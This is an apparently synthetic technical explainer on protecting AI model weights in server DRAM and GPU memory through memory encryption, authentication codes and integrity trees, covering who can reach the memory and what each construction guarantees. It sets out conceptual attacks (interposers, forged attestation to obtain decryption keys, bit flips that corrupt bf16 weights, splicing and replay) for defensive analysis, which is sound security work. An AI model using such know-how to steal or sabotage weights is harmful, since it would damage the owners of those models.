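# Memory encryption and integrity trees for protecting AI model weights in DRAM and GPU memory

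## How model weights lie in memory, and who can reach them

Memory encryption is a hardware technique in which a processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so anyone who taps the wires or copies the chips gets only ciphertext. An integrity tree is a tree of checksums or counters that covers the memory and has its root inside the processor chip. It lets the processor detect when someone has altered a stored value or put an old one back. Engineers devised both for computers in general. They matter for artificial intelligence because a trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a server must hold them in memory to run the model.

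Model developers often rent GPUs in cloud companies' data centres, where they control the software but neither the machine nor the links around it (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). Manufacturers sell servers for this situation under the label "confidential computing", which means protecting data while a program uses it. These servers encrypt their memory but do not check that its contents are current. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the move of secure computing from PC chips to server chips, which removed earlier protections against alteration and replay.

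### From storage to the GPU

Take a model of 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Its weights fill 140 GB.

The weights file can be stored encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design in which the owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key held in a key management system (KMS), a service that performs decryptions under a policy and does not release its own keys. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot read its 140 GB without the data key, but can keep the copy in case the key leaks later.

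To run the model, the server copies the file into its main memory, which is DRAM. The DRAM sits on modules, small circuit boards that plug into sockets near the processor; current servers use the DDR5 generation. A memory controller on the processor chip moves data to and from the modules in cache lines, usually of 64 bytes, so the example model occupies about 2.2 billion lines. These lines travel over separate sets of wires called channels. Intel's confidential mode requires at least eight modules, according to Chuang and colleagues, and eight DDR5 modules provide sixteen channels. If the addresses are spread evenly across sixteen channels, each carries a little under 9 GB of the model.

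The program must decrypt the weight file before using it, so the weights have to become readable somewhere in this memory. An ordinary server then stores the plaintext in its memory modules without encrypting it again. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the weights among the data that a privileged operator can read there and on the links between chips. A confidential server has an encryption engine in its memory controller. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this engine encrypts each virtual machine's memory under its own temporary key. The plaintext then exists only in the processor's cores and caches.

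The GPU, which does nearly all the arithmetic, is a separate device connected over PCIe, the link between a processor and its add-on cards. It cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the driver therefore encrypts the weights again, under a session key shared with the GPU, and puts them in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it and decrypts it into its own memory. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link itself and do without the buffer if the processor supports the same protocol.

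Data-centre GPUs hold the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that share a package with the GPU chip, so there is no socket between the two. A serving program loads the weights once at start-up, reads them on every pass through the model and never modifies them, as Jain and colleagues point out. An H100, from the older Hopper generation, has 80 GB of HBM according to NVIDIA, so the example model needs two H100s. In confidential mode it needs eight, because a virtual machine on Hopper can use either one GPU or all eight in the server, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Those eight GPUs exchange data in plaintext over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, whereas Blackwell encrypts this traffic.

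The H100 appears to hold weights in HBM as plaintext; *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes its HBM as unprotected. The same study says Blackwell encrypts HBM, though no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode for testing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a performance study, also says the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues disagree about Blackwell. They say that confidential mode in both generations restricts who can read HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext, because encrypting every access would add too much overhead. NVIDIA's release notes do announce encryption between the GPU and its memory for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but that card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, so this tells us little about HBM. Given the disagreement, an owner of weights would do best to assume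 that HBM holds them in plaintext.

Manufacturers draw a trust boundary around the parts that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold, and anything outside it may be hostile. For a server processor, the boundary follows the chip package, so the DDR5 modules fall outside it and their contents need encryption. For a data-centre GPU, the boundary encloses the whole package, including the HBM.

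### Reading, altering and replaying

Confidentiality means that someone who sees the memory contents learns nothing about the data. An attacker breaks it by reading the data, and reading weights amounts to stealing them, because a competitor can serve or fine-tune the copy at almost no further cost. Weights are unusually easy to steal this way because they sit in long contiguous runs in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that the raw bytes are therefore enough to recover layer boundaries, tensor shapes and parameter values. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from PCIe packets alone. Weights also stay fixed in memory, so an attacker who can see only part of them at a time can return for the rest and join the pieces.

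Integrity means that the processor detects any change to the data that it did not make itself. An attacker can violate it by overwriting a line, or by splicing, which moves a valid encrypted line from one address to another. An attacker could use either method on weights to sabotage the model. A model with a corrupted layer may still return text, and the arithmetic includes no check that would detect the corruption. Encryption alone does not prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that tampering with encrypted data in transit can cause unnoticed errors, even though the attacker has little control over the result. Making a model misbehave in a chosen way would take far more control.

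Freshness means that a read returns the last value written, not an older valid one. A replay (or rollback) attack violates freshness. The attacker records an encrypted line and later puts it back, or suppresses a write so that the old line remains. With model weights, the attacker would aim to restore an older model, such as one the owner had withdrawn because of a flaw.

An attacker can restore an older model by replaying its ciphertext in memory only if that model occupied the same addresses in the same running virtual machine, as it would if the owner swapped in new weights without a restart. Weights do not change while a model is being served, and a new virtual machine gets a new key, under which old ciphertext decrypts to noise. An attacker might also put an old encrypted file back in storage, which memory protection could not detect. Replay probably threatens the data around the weights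 more than the weights themselves, because program state and keys do change.

NVIDIA's design gives the weights all three guarantees on the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues explain that both ends count messages and mix the count into the encryption, so a replayed message fails its check. This works because messages on a channel arrive in order, whereas the processor may read any of the 2.2 billion lines of memory at any moment. It would therefore need a count for each line, kept where no attacker can roll it back.

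### Attestation and the release of the key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. A TEE that is a whole virtual machine is called a confidential VM; Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A cloud customer normally has to trust both the cloud company and the supplier of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential Computing* that a customer using a confidential VM has to trust only the hardware manufacturer. *Security Model*, the documentation for a commercial service from the model developer Cohere, accordingly puts the trust boundary around a confidential VM and an NVIDIA GPU.

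Owners of model weights need to verify that isolation is on before they can rely on it, and attestation lets them do so. The hardware signs a report on the software it runs, and a remote party checks the signature. NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each GPU at manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the report-signing key is derived from this private key, and each report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate and compares the hashes with a list of expected values. The CPU supplies a similar report on the confidential VM.

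In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the confidential VM generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the report it sends to the KMS. The KMS sends back the data key, encrypted with that public key, only after it verifies the report. Anyone who holds the private key can decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the 140 GB of weights.

The KMS relies on the report's signature because it has no other evidence about the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server that still had fully trusted status, then used it to sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A thief who can forge a report this way can get the data key from the KMS and decrypt the weights on their own machine, without touching the memory that holds them. The signing key may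 therefore be the most valuable data in a server's memory, and because it is only a few dozen bytes long, an encryption scheme that leaks very little can still expose it.

### Who can reach the memory

On an ordinary server, an administrator with root, the highest privilege on the host, can read the model straight out of memory without any tools. Another way in is the baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which technicians use to service the machine remotely. Confidential VMs are meant to keep the host administrator out, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists an administrator who reads guest memory among the threats its reference design covers. Gu and colleagues tested a small part of such claims by reading through an H100's register space from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of the locations returned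 zero, but another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they mean.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account could use its administrator access to edit the key management service (KMS) policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any hardware.

A technician with a few minutes at the rack can add hardware. An interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket, exposes the traffic passing through it, and a PCIe analyser does the same for the link to the GPU. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls the interposer attack of Chuang and colleagues a "three-minute attack", but it also requires a compromised operating system kernel, so the technician also needs root access or an accomplice who has it. The equipment cost under $1,000. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution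 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel (2025) both class such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. HBM has no socket for such a board.

Someone who tampers with the supply chain has the same tools and more time. They could tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre, the vendor's source code, or the environment where the owner builds the program that will handle decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list all three. Attestation catches only some of this tampering because it compares hashes of firmware and configuration, and a passive board under a memory module changes neither. Malicious code added during the build would also pass, because the expected hash would be computed from the tampered program.

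A state laboratory can open the chip package. Gu and colleagues exclude this attack from the threat model of confidential GPUs, and add that the dense packaging gives an attacker a high chance of destroying the silicon. That risk would not deter a laboratory with a budget for many chips. But DRAM loses its contents without power, so the probe would have to succeed on a running GPU. The key fused into the chip survives a power cut and, given how key release works, may be the better target. RAND reserves the top two of its five security levels for model weights for attackers of roughly this class.

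### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about protection against these people varies widely in strength. Mathematical analysis shows what a construction guarantees if the chip implements it faithfully. Simulation estimates the overhead of an unbuilt design, using the workloads and memory model that its designers chose. A manufacturer's documents establish what the manufacturer promises and, often more usefully, what it declines to promise. Timing runs on shipped machines measure the actual slowdown, but only for the protection built into those machines. A successful attack proves that the tested machine has a weakness, but the lack of a published attack is only weak evidence of security. Assessments of what insiders and states can do rest largely on judgement, because the best-equipped attackers do not publish.

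## What encryption and authentication codes can and cannot guarantee

A memory controller encrypts cache lines in one of two main ways. AES-XTS mixes the line's address into the encryption and stores only the ciphertext. Counter mode also mixes in a counter that increases with each write, and the controller has to store that counter. Neither mode can detect a change to the line, so designers add a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. Each construction's guarantees follow from its definition, provided that the underlying cipher is sound and the keys never leave the chip.

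That cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses a secret key to turn one 16-byte block into another. With a given key, different inputs always give different outputs, and nobody without the key can predict the output for a new input. A 64-byte cache line holds four such blocks. Both modes also use XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original.

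### AES-XTS

Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define the mode for disks, its original purpose:

C = AES(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is a plaintext block, C is its ciphertext, K is the key, and T is the tweak, a 16-byte value that depends only on the block's location. The tweak is AES(K′, N) · αʲ, where K′ is a second key, N is the disk sector number, and j is the block's position within the sector. Multiplying by α shifts the bits one place left and, if a 1 falls off the end, XORs the result with a fixed constant. *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, by Wang, Kotra and colleagues, describes the memory version, in which the cache line's address replaces the sector number and j runs from 0 to 3. One AES computation therefore gives the tweaks for a whole line. To decrypt, the controller recomputes T and then calculates P = AES⁻¹(K, C ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

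Nothing in these formulas changes with time, so if a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, K, T and therefore C are the same both times. Equal ciphertext at one address also means equal data, because AES never gives the same output for two different inputs. Anyone recording the memory traffic can therefore tell which 16-byte blocks a write changed. Rogaway (2011) notes in *Evaluation of Some Blockcipher Modes of Operation* that XTS leaks the equality of blocks across time but not across position. Hiding equality across position helps protect weights. If a model contains long runs of zeros, plain AES would turn every zero block into the same ciphertext, whereas under XTS the ciphertexts look unrelated.

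Comparing ciphertexts also lets an attacker test guesses. If they can get the machine to write a guess at the address where a secret was stored, matching ciphertext confirms the guess. This works well when a block has only a few possible contents, but a block of eight unknown weights has far too many. Weights also stay fixed while a server uses them, so comparing their ciphertext over time normally reveals only that they have not changed. Loading a fine-tuned model over its predecessor would also reveal which blocks were left unchanged by fine-tuning. Cryptographic keys are at much greater risk because programs process them in small steps and repeatedly write intermediate values to the same addresses. The experiments that later extracted signing keys from encrypted memory relied on this repetition.

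Disk encryption can tolerate the leak more easily. Brož and Sedláček note that its simplest threat model is a stolen device, which gives the thief only one snapshot of the ciphertext and nothing to compare it with. An interposer records every write for as long as it stays in the socket. The American standards body NIST approved XTS only for storage devices. Dworkin (2010), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, adds that its designers did not intend it for data in transit, a description that also fits data on a memory channel. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announces a draft revision, also concerned with storage, that clarifies the scope of use and limits how much data one key may encrypt.

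The other main weakness is that the controller cannot detect altered ciphertext. Altered ciphertext decrypts to noise, and according to Wang and colleagues, flipping one bit of it flips about half the bits of the plaintext block. But every 16-byte string is the valid encryption of something, so the controller cannot recognise the noise and passes it on to the program. Dworkin explains that the engineers behind the standard wanted encryption that did not lengthen the data, which left no room for a checksum. He still rates XTS above the other approved modes without authentication because it gives an attacker less control over the decrypted data.

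An attacker can produce meaningful data instead of noise by restoring an old ciphertext block at its original address, where it decrypts correctly. Because XTS encrypts each 16-byte block separately, the attacker can also mix old and new blocks within one cache line.

XTS also has a weakness that arises when P ⊕ T happens to be the same for two blocks at different addresses. An attacker who knows both plaintexts can recognise the match, because C₁ ⊕ C₂ then equals P₁ ⊕ P₂. If they can also choose what the machine writes at one address, they can make the other decrypt to any value they want. Brož and Sedláček estimate the probability of a match as the square of the number of blocks, divided by 2¹²⁸. The 140 GB example model fills about 2³³ blocks, which gives 2⁻⁶². A server constantly rewrites much of its memory, so the number of encryptions can grow well beyond the number of stored blocks.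 At 100 GB of writes a second, it would reach 2⁴⁹ in a day, raising the probability to about one in a billion. This is still less likely than the leak from repeated data, which is certain.

### Counter mode

Counter mode never passes the data through AES at all. The controller encrypts the address and the counter to get a pad, a block of bits that looks random, and XORs the pad with the data:

C = P ⊕ AES(K, address, counter)

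*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the version that Intel built for SGX, an earlier TEE that isolates part of a program. The 128-bit input to AES has 34 bits for the line's address, 2 bits for the block within the line, 56 bits for the counter, and zeros in the rest. The counter goes up at every write, so the same data written twice to one address gets different pads and unrelated ciphertexts. An observer can therefore no longer test guesses about the data by comparing ciphertexts.

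Gueron also proves that an attacker who collects q encrypted lines can distinguish them from random bits with an advantage over chance of at most q²/2¹²⁵, plus any advantage gained from weaknesses in AES itself. For the 2³¹ lines of the example model, the first term is 2⁻⁶³. Under XTS, by contrast, an attacker can tell the ciphertext from random bits after two writes of the same data to one address.

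In counter mode, the pad does not depend on the data, so the controller can compute it while the data is still on its way from memory. With XTS, the controller cannot start decrypting until the data arrives, and Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 10 nanoseconds per access on an Intel server processor. However, counter mode often requires the controller to fetch the counter from memory too. Wang and colleagues say mainstream products dropped counters to avoid these extra accesses.

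The confidentiality of counter mode depends entirely on never using a pad twice. If the controller encrypts P₁ and P₂ with the same pad, the pad cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ pad) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ pad) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two plaintexts are encrypted with the same pad, an attacker who knows one can recover the other from the ciphertexts. Operating systems commonly fill memory with zeros before a program uses it. If the zeros and the weights that replace them share a pad, the ciphertext of the zeros is the pad, and one XOR reveals the weights in full. Rogaway describes the result of such reuse as a complete failure of privacy. The pad must also depend on the address, because a serving program loads its weights once, which leaves most of the lines holding them with similar low counter values. Without the address, a huge number of the 2.2 billion lines would share pads.

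A counter that reached its maximum and started again would also repeat pads. Gueron calculates that exhausting a 56-bit counter would take about eight years of uninterrupted writing. An attacker can cause a repeat sooner by tampering with the counters, which, as Yitbarek and Austin (2018) point out in *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption*, are stored as plaintext in ordinary memory. If an attacker sets a counter back from 9 to 8, the controller will use 9 again at the next write and repeat a pad. Counter mode therefore keeps data confidential only if something protects the counters from rollback, a requirement that doesn't apply to XTS because it has no counters.

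Neither mode hides addresses. Gueron's design is not meant to prevent traffic analysis, so an observer can still learn which lines the processor writes and when. Reads are also visible on a memory channel. A model running on a processor looks up each word of a prompt in an embedding table, the part of the weights that turns words into numbers. The address of each lookup could reveal the word, unless that row of the table was already in the processor's cache.

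### A flipped bit in a model weight

Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The magnitude of an ordinary value is a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by 2 to the power e − 127, where e is the exponent field read as an integer. For example, the nearest bf16 value to 0.02 is 1.28125 × 2⁻⁶, which has an exponent field of 121 and is stored as 0 01111001 0100100.

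Under counter mode without a MAC, the controller decrypts by XORing the ciphertext with the pad, so an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a bf16 weight of about 0.02 raises its exponent field from 121 to 249 and changes the weight to about 7 × 10³⁶. The attacker does not need to know the weight, because every bf16 number with magnitude below 2 has a 0 in that position and trained weights are usually much smaller than that. Once such a value enters a layer's sums, it will swamp the other terms, and the model will probably produce nonsense.

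Flipping other bits can cause subtler damage. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02, and flipping the exponent bit worth 4 gives about 0.32. An attacker who knows the plaintext of a line, for example because the owner runs a public model, can replace it with any line they choose. They XOR the ciphertext with both the old data and the new data, and the controller decrypts the result to the new data. By repeating this over many lines, the attacker could install a different model without learning the key.

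Under XTS, the same single flip garbles a 16-byte block, turning each of its eight bf16 weights into a random 16-bit pattern. Half of all such patterns have a 1 as the top exponent bit, so on average four of the eight weights end up with a magnitude of 2 or more, or are no longer valid numbers. The chance that at least one exceeds 10³⁰ in magnitude or is invalid is about 60 per cent. XTS therefore stops an attacker from choosing the new values but does little to stop them from wrecking the model.

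### Authentication codes and the length of the tag

A MAC detects such changes. The controller computes a tag from the line and a secret key, and stores it in memory with the line:

tag = MAC(K, data, address, counter)

At each read, the memory controller recomputes the tag from the data it received and compares the result with the stored tag. An ordinary checksum would not work, because an attacker who altered the line could compute a matching one.

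In Gueron's design, the tag is h(C) ⊕ AES(K₂, address, counter), cut to 56 bits. The function h splits the encrypted line C into eight 8-byte words, multiplies each by its own secret number and adds the products, all in a finite field. Anyone who changes the line changes h(C) by an amount they cannot predict without the secret numbers. The AES term masks h(C), so the stored tags do not reveal those numbers. If a tag does not match, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine must restart with new keys.

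An attacker can still guess an n-bit tag with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so success takes 2ⁿ attempts on average. Gueron proves that seeing even 2⁵⁶ genuine tags improves the odds only marginally, which makes blind guessing the best available attack. He assumes one guess per millisecond, far faster than any real machine restarts. At that rate, guessing tags of three different lengths would take the following times.

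| Tag length | Chance per guess | Average time at one guess per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | 3 days |
| 56 bits | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 million years |
| 64 bits | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years |

The result for 28 bits depends heavily on what happens after a wrong guess. If each one forced a five-minute restart, the average time to a correct guess would rise from three days to about 2,500 years. An attacker with a thousand servers could cut that to two and a half years, though the owner would presumably notice the crashes. With 56 or 64 bits, the restart time hardly matters.

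Designers shorten tags to save space. A 64-bit tag for each 64-byte line adds an eighth to the memory needed, or 17.5 GB for the example model. *MAPS* (Lehman, Hilton and Lee) uses tags of this length. Yitbarek and Austin avoid the extra space by using the 64 bits per line that many server memory modules reserve for error correction. These bits hold a 56-bit tag and 7 bits that correct errors in the tag. *Morphable Counters* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues) uses the same bits for a 54-bit tag and a 10-bit correction code. Wang and colleagues report that an Intel design based on XTS stores a 28-bit tag in some of the error-correction bits.

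Wang and colleagues argue that counter mode needs longer tags than XTS because a successful forgery under counter mode lets an attacker flip exactly the bits they choose, whereas under XTS it only produces a block of noise. This is a reasonable case for using short tags with XTS to protect against sabotage, though the bf16 example shows that noise is enough to ruin a model. Rogaway is stricter about GMAC, which is built on similar principles to Gueron's MAC. He warns of practical attacks on tags of 64 bits or fewer if the system does not limit how often an attacker can try. Gueron's design imposes that limit by locking after a single failure.

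### Splicing and replay

In a splicing attack, the attacker moves an encrypted line, with its tag and counter, from address A to address B. If the tag covered only the data and the counter, the controller would accept the line. If the tag also covers the address, the controller computes a tag for B and compares it with the stored tag, which was computed for A. The two match only with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the same as if the attacker had guessed the tag.

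Replay is different because the attacker returns a line to its own address. Suppose a line of model weights is first written with counter value 1, and the attacker copies its ciphertext, tag and counter. The owner later loads a corrected model at the same addresses, which raises the counter to 2. The attacker then restores all three old items. At the next read, the controller uses counter value 1 and decrypts the old weights correctly. The tag it computes over the old data, the address and the counter matches the tag in memory, so the check passes. Restoring only the data and the tag would fail, because the controller would use counter value 2. Saileshwar and colleagues and Yitbarek and Austin both describe this replay of all three items. A longer tag does not prevent it, because the attacker reuses a valid tag and doesn't have to guess one.

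Stale data can let an attacker run forged code. In Gueron's example, the attacker loads a forged program into an SGX enclave, the isolated area where protected code runs, and records its encrypted memory. They then load the genuine program and replace part of it with the recording. The processor would run the forged code while its attestation report still named the genuine program, so a key management service would release the key for the weights to the forged code.

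Without protection against replay, counter mode can lose confidentiality and integrity as well as return stale data. After an attacker rolls the counter back from 2 to 1, the next write uses 2 again. The pad repeats, which exposes the XOR of two plaintexts. The mask on the tag also repeats, so XORing the two tags leaves h(C₁) ⊕ h(C₂). In Gueron's design, each such pair gives the attacker 56 linear equations for the 512 secret bits inside h. About ten pairs would be enough to solve for all the bits, and the attacker could then forge tags. XTS with a MAC over the data and the address has no counters to repeat, so replay returns old data but reveals nothing new about the keys or the plaintext. XTS is therefore the safer choice for a manufacturer that does not intend to check freshness.

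A processor could detect replay by keeping its own copy of every counter on the chip. But at 56 bits per line, the counters for the example model take up about 15 GB, far more than the chip can hold, so designers use integrity trees instead.

The table below gives the outcome of each attack. "Alarm" means the check fails, except for a 2⁻ⁿ chance that the attacker guesses correctly, and "noise" means the program receives random data without warning.

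| Construction | Read | Guess by comparison | Alter | Splice | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Succeeds | Unnecessary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AES-XTS alone | Fails | Succeeds if data repeats at one address | Noise | Noise | Succeeds |
| AES-XTS with a MAC over data and address | Fails | Succeeds if data repeats at one address | Alarm | Alarm | Succeeds |
| Counter mode alone | Fails unless a pad repeats | Fails unless a pad repeats | Flips chosen bits | Noise | Succeeds, and later writes repeat pads |
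| Counter mode with a MAC over data, address and counter | Fails unless a pad repeats | Fails unless a pad repeats | Alarm | Alarm | Succeeds, and later writes repeat pads |
| Counter mode with a MAC and an integrity tree | Fails | Fails | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

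## How counters and integrity trees detect stale memory

The processor can store its 15 GB of counters in ordinary memory if it keeps a short on-chip value that changes whenever any counter changes. That value is the root of an integrity tree. Designers first used a tree of hashes over all the data, then a smaller tree of hashes over the counters alone, and finally a tree made of counters, which is the design Intel shipped in SGX.

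### A hash tree over all the data

Ralph Merkle described the original tree structure in 1980. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that nobody can reproduce from different data.

To protect four lines of weights, W1 to W4, for example, the processor computes a hash of each, H1 to H4. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, H3 and H4 to get H34, and H12 and H34 to get the root. Only the root stays on the chip. To read W3, the processor fetches W3, H4 and H12 from memory, recomputes H3, H34 and the root, and compares the result with the root on the chip. If an attacker has put back an old W3, H3 comes out differently, and so do H34 and the root. Putting back old hashes as well doesn't help, because the attacker would need values that hash to the current root.

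A Merkle tree already detects every replay, without counters or keys. In *Caches and Merkle Trees for Efficient Memory Authentication* (2002), Gassend, Suh and colleagues at MIT worked out how to build the tree into a processor. They found that careless placement of the checking hardware greatly increases memory traffic, and reduced the traffic by integrating the tree with one of the processor's caches. A cached node is inside the chip, where an attacker cannot touch it, so the processor can stop checking there as if it had reached the root. The same group later designed AEGIS, an early secure processor.

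However, with 128-bit hashes, four of which fit in a 64-byte line, the tree takes up a quarter of the machine's memory. Its nodes also leave less room in the cache for data. In simulations by Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues (2007), they filled 32 per cent of the processor's 1 MB cache on average and almost half of it in the worst-affected programs.

### Why protecting the counters is enough

Rogers and colleagues made these measurements in *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*, where they proposed a much smaller tree. They started from the observation that a MAC on each line already catches alteration and splicing, so the tree has only replay left to catch. They then argued that the tree need not cover the data at all if three conditions hold:

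- every line has its own MAC, made with a secret key;
- the MAC covers the line's address and counter as well as its data;
- the counters themselves are current.

The replay in the previous section worked only because the attacker rolled back the counter along with the data and the tag. If the counter is guaranteed to be current, the attacker would have to forge a valid tag for the old data under the new counter, which requires the key.

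This design, called a Bonsai Merkle tree, stores the counters for a 4 KB page in one 64-byte line, so the tree has a sixty-fourth as many bytes to protect and, with four hashes to a line, three fewer levels. In simulation, it reduced the average slowdown from 12.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. For the programs that used memory most heavily, the slowdown fell from above 60 per cent in some cases to below 15 per cent. Those programs resemble a model reading its weights more closely than the average does. The simulated machine had 1 GB of memory and let programs continue before a check had finished, so these figures are a better guide to the improvement over the old tree than to the slowdown on a server. The saving in space was smaller, because every line of data still needs its own tag. With 128-bit tags, tags and tree nodes together took 20 per cent of memory, nearly all of it for the tags on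 data.

### The counter tree in Intel's first SGX

Intel's memory encryption engine for SGX applies the Bonsai argument at each level of its integrity tree. If a MAC and a current counter are enough to protect a line of data, they can also protect a line of counters. The parent node therefore needs only a counter that changes each time the controller writes the child to memory, rather than a hash of the child.

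In Gueron's design, a 64-byte line holds eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit tag. The controller computes the tag from the eight counters, the line's address and one counter in the parent line. It computes the parent's tag the same way, using a counter one level further up, and so on to the root, whose counters need no tag because they never leave the chip.

| Part of the 128 MB region | What it holds | Size | Place |
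|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Encrypted lines | 96 MB | DRAM |
| Counters and tags for the data | One of each per line | 24 MB | DRAM |
| Tree level 1 | Counters for the lines of data counters | 1.5 MB | DRAM |
| Tree level 2 | Counters for level 1 | 192 KB | DRAM |
| Tree level 3 | Counters for level 2 | 24 KB | DRAM |
| Root | Counters for level 3 | 4 KB | On the chip |

Gaps that simplify the addressing make up the rest of the region.

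A counter tree has two practical advantages over a hash tree. Updates to a hash tree must proceed level by level because each new hash is an input to the next. In a counter tree, every new counter value is available in advance, so the controller can compute all the tags at once. Counters can also be shortened, whereas shortening hashes makes them easier to forge. Saileshwar and colleagues point out that a hash tree with 64-bit hashes can have at most eight children per line.

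Gueron's engine updates a counter by shifting its bits and flipping a few of them, which takes less circuitry than adding 1. The resulting values are not in numerical order, but the security argument requires only that they do not repeat, and the counter goes through all 2⁵⁶ − 1 nonzero values before returning to the first.

*Memory encryption for general-purpose processors* (2016) describes the engine as the first protection of this kind in a widely deployed general-purpose processor. Gueron tested an early sample of the chip by running a Go-playing program inside and outside an enclave. Over ten inputs, the program ran 2.2 to 14 per cent slower inside the enclave, with an average slowdown of 5.5 per cent. He chose a program that fitted entirely into the protected region, which a large model would not.

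A program too big for 96 MB has to swap pages in and out of the protected region. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) simulated the effects of the tree and the swapping separately. The tree alone reduced performance by 17 per cent, and swapping alone reduced it by 82 per cent. The paper gives a figure of up to about 40,000 processor cycles per swap. At 40,000 cycles, the swapping for one pass through the 140 GB example model, in 4 KB pages, would take over six minutes on a 3.6 GHz core. Covering more memory avoids the swaps but requires a bigger tree, and in the same simulations a rival design with a tree for 512 GB reduced performance by 34 per cent. Intel dropped the tree when it moved SGX to servers.

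### One read and one write

Suppose the processor needs a line of weights at address A that is not in its caches. With an SGX-style tree, the memory controller takes the following steps.

1. It works out from A where the line's tag, its counter and each tree node above the counter lie. The layout is fixed, so this takes only a rearrangement of address bits.
2. It fetches the encrypted line and its tag, and looks for the counter in the metadata cache, the on-chip store for recently used counters and tree nodes. If the counter is there, the controller can trust it and skip to step 5.
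3. Otherwise it fetches the line that contains the counter, then looks for that line's parent in the cache. It continues upwards until it finds a cached node or reaches the root.
4. It checks the tag of each line it fetched, using the counter in the line's parent.
5. It computes the tag of the weights from the verified counter and compares it with the stored tag. If they match, it passes the decrypted weights to the processor.

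When the metadata cache is empty, a read on SGX fetches six lines from DRAM: the data, its tag, its counter and three tree nodes. When the counter is cached, the read fetches only the data and its tag. As Lehman and colleagues note, a missing counter therefore causes many more DRAM reads than a missing tag, because only the counter has to be checked against the tree.

A write begins with the same steps, because the controller must verify the old counter before changing it. Eight counters share a line and a tag, so changing one requires a new tag over all eight. Gueron describes an attacker who restores an old weight line, its old tag and its old counter just before the processor writes to a neighbouring line. If the controller raised the neighbour's counter and computed the new tag without checking first, that tag would make the attacker's old counter appear valid.

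After the check, the controller increments the counter, encrypts the line with the new pad, computes a new tag, and writes the ciphertext and tag to memory. The line of counters has now changed, so its tag and the counter in its parent must change too. The controller can update every level up to the root immediately, or it can keep the changed line in the metadata cache until the cache evicts it. On eviction, the controller increments the counter in the parent, computes the line's new tag, and writes the line to memory. The changed parent then stays in the cache until it is evicted in the same way. Many writes to the same page can therefore share one update, and few updates reach the upper levels.

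Delaying updates to the tree in memory is safe because the chip holds the current values in the meantime. If the power fails, those values are lost and the tree no longer matches the root. This is harmless for weights in a server's DRAM, which loses its contents too, and the engine uses new keys after a restart anyway. It is a problem for memory that keeps its data without power. Freij, Zhou and Solihin (2021), in *Bonsai Merkle Forests*, found that updating the root of a Bonsai tree in such memory added 426 per cent to running time in simulation. They reduced this to 3.5 per cent by splitting the tree into many and keeping the roots in a small cache that survives a power failure.

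### The argument for freshness

The root is current because it never leaves the chip. Suppose a current node holds the counter value c for one of its children. The controller raises that counter every time it writes the child to memory, and values do not repeat, so it has computed exactly one tag for the child's address under c, at the most recent write. A line from memory that passes the check under c is either what the controller last wrote or a forgery, and a forgery succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁶. The child is therefore current as well. Repeating this step down the tree shows that the data's own counter is current and then, by the Bonsai argument, that the data is too.

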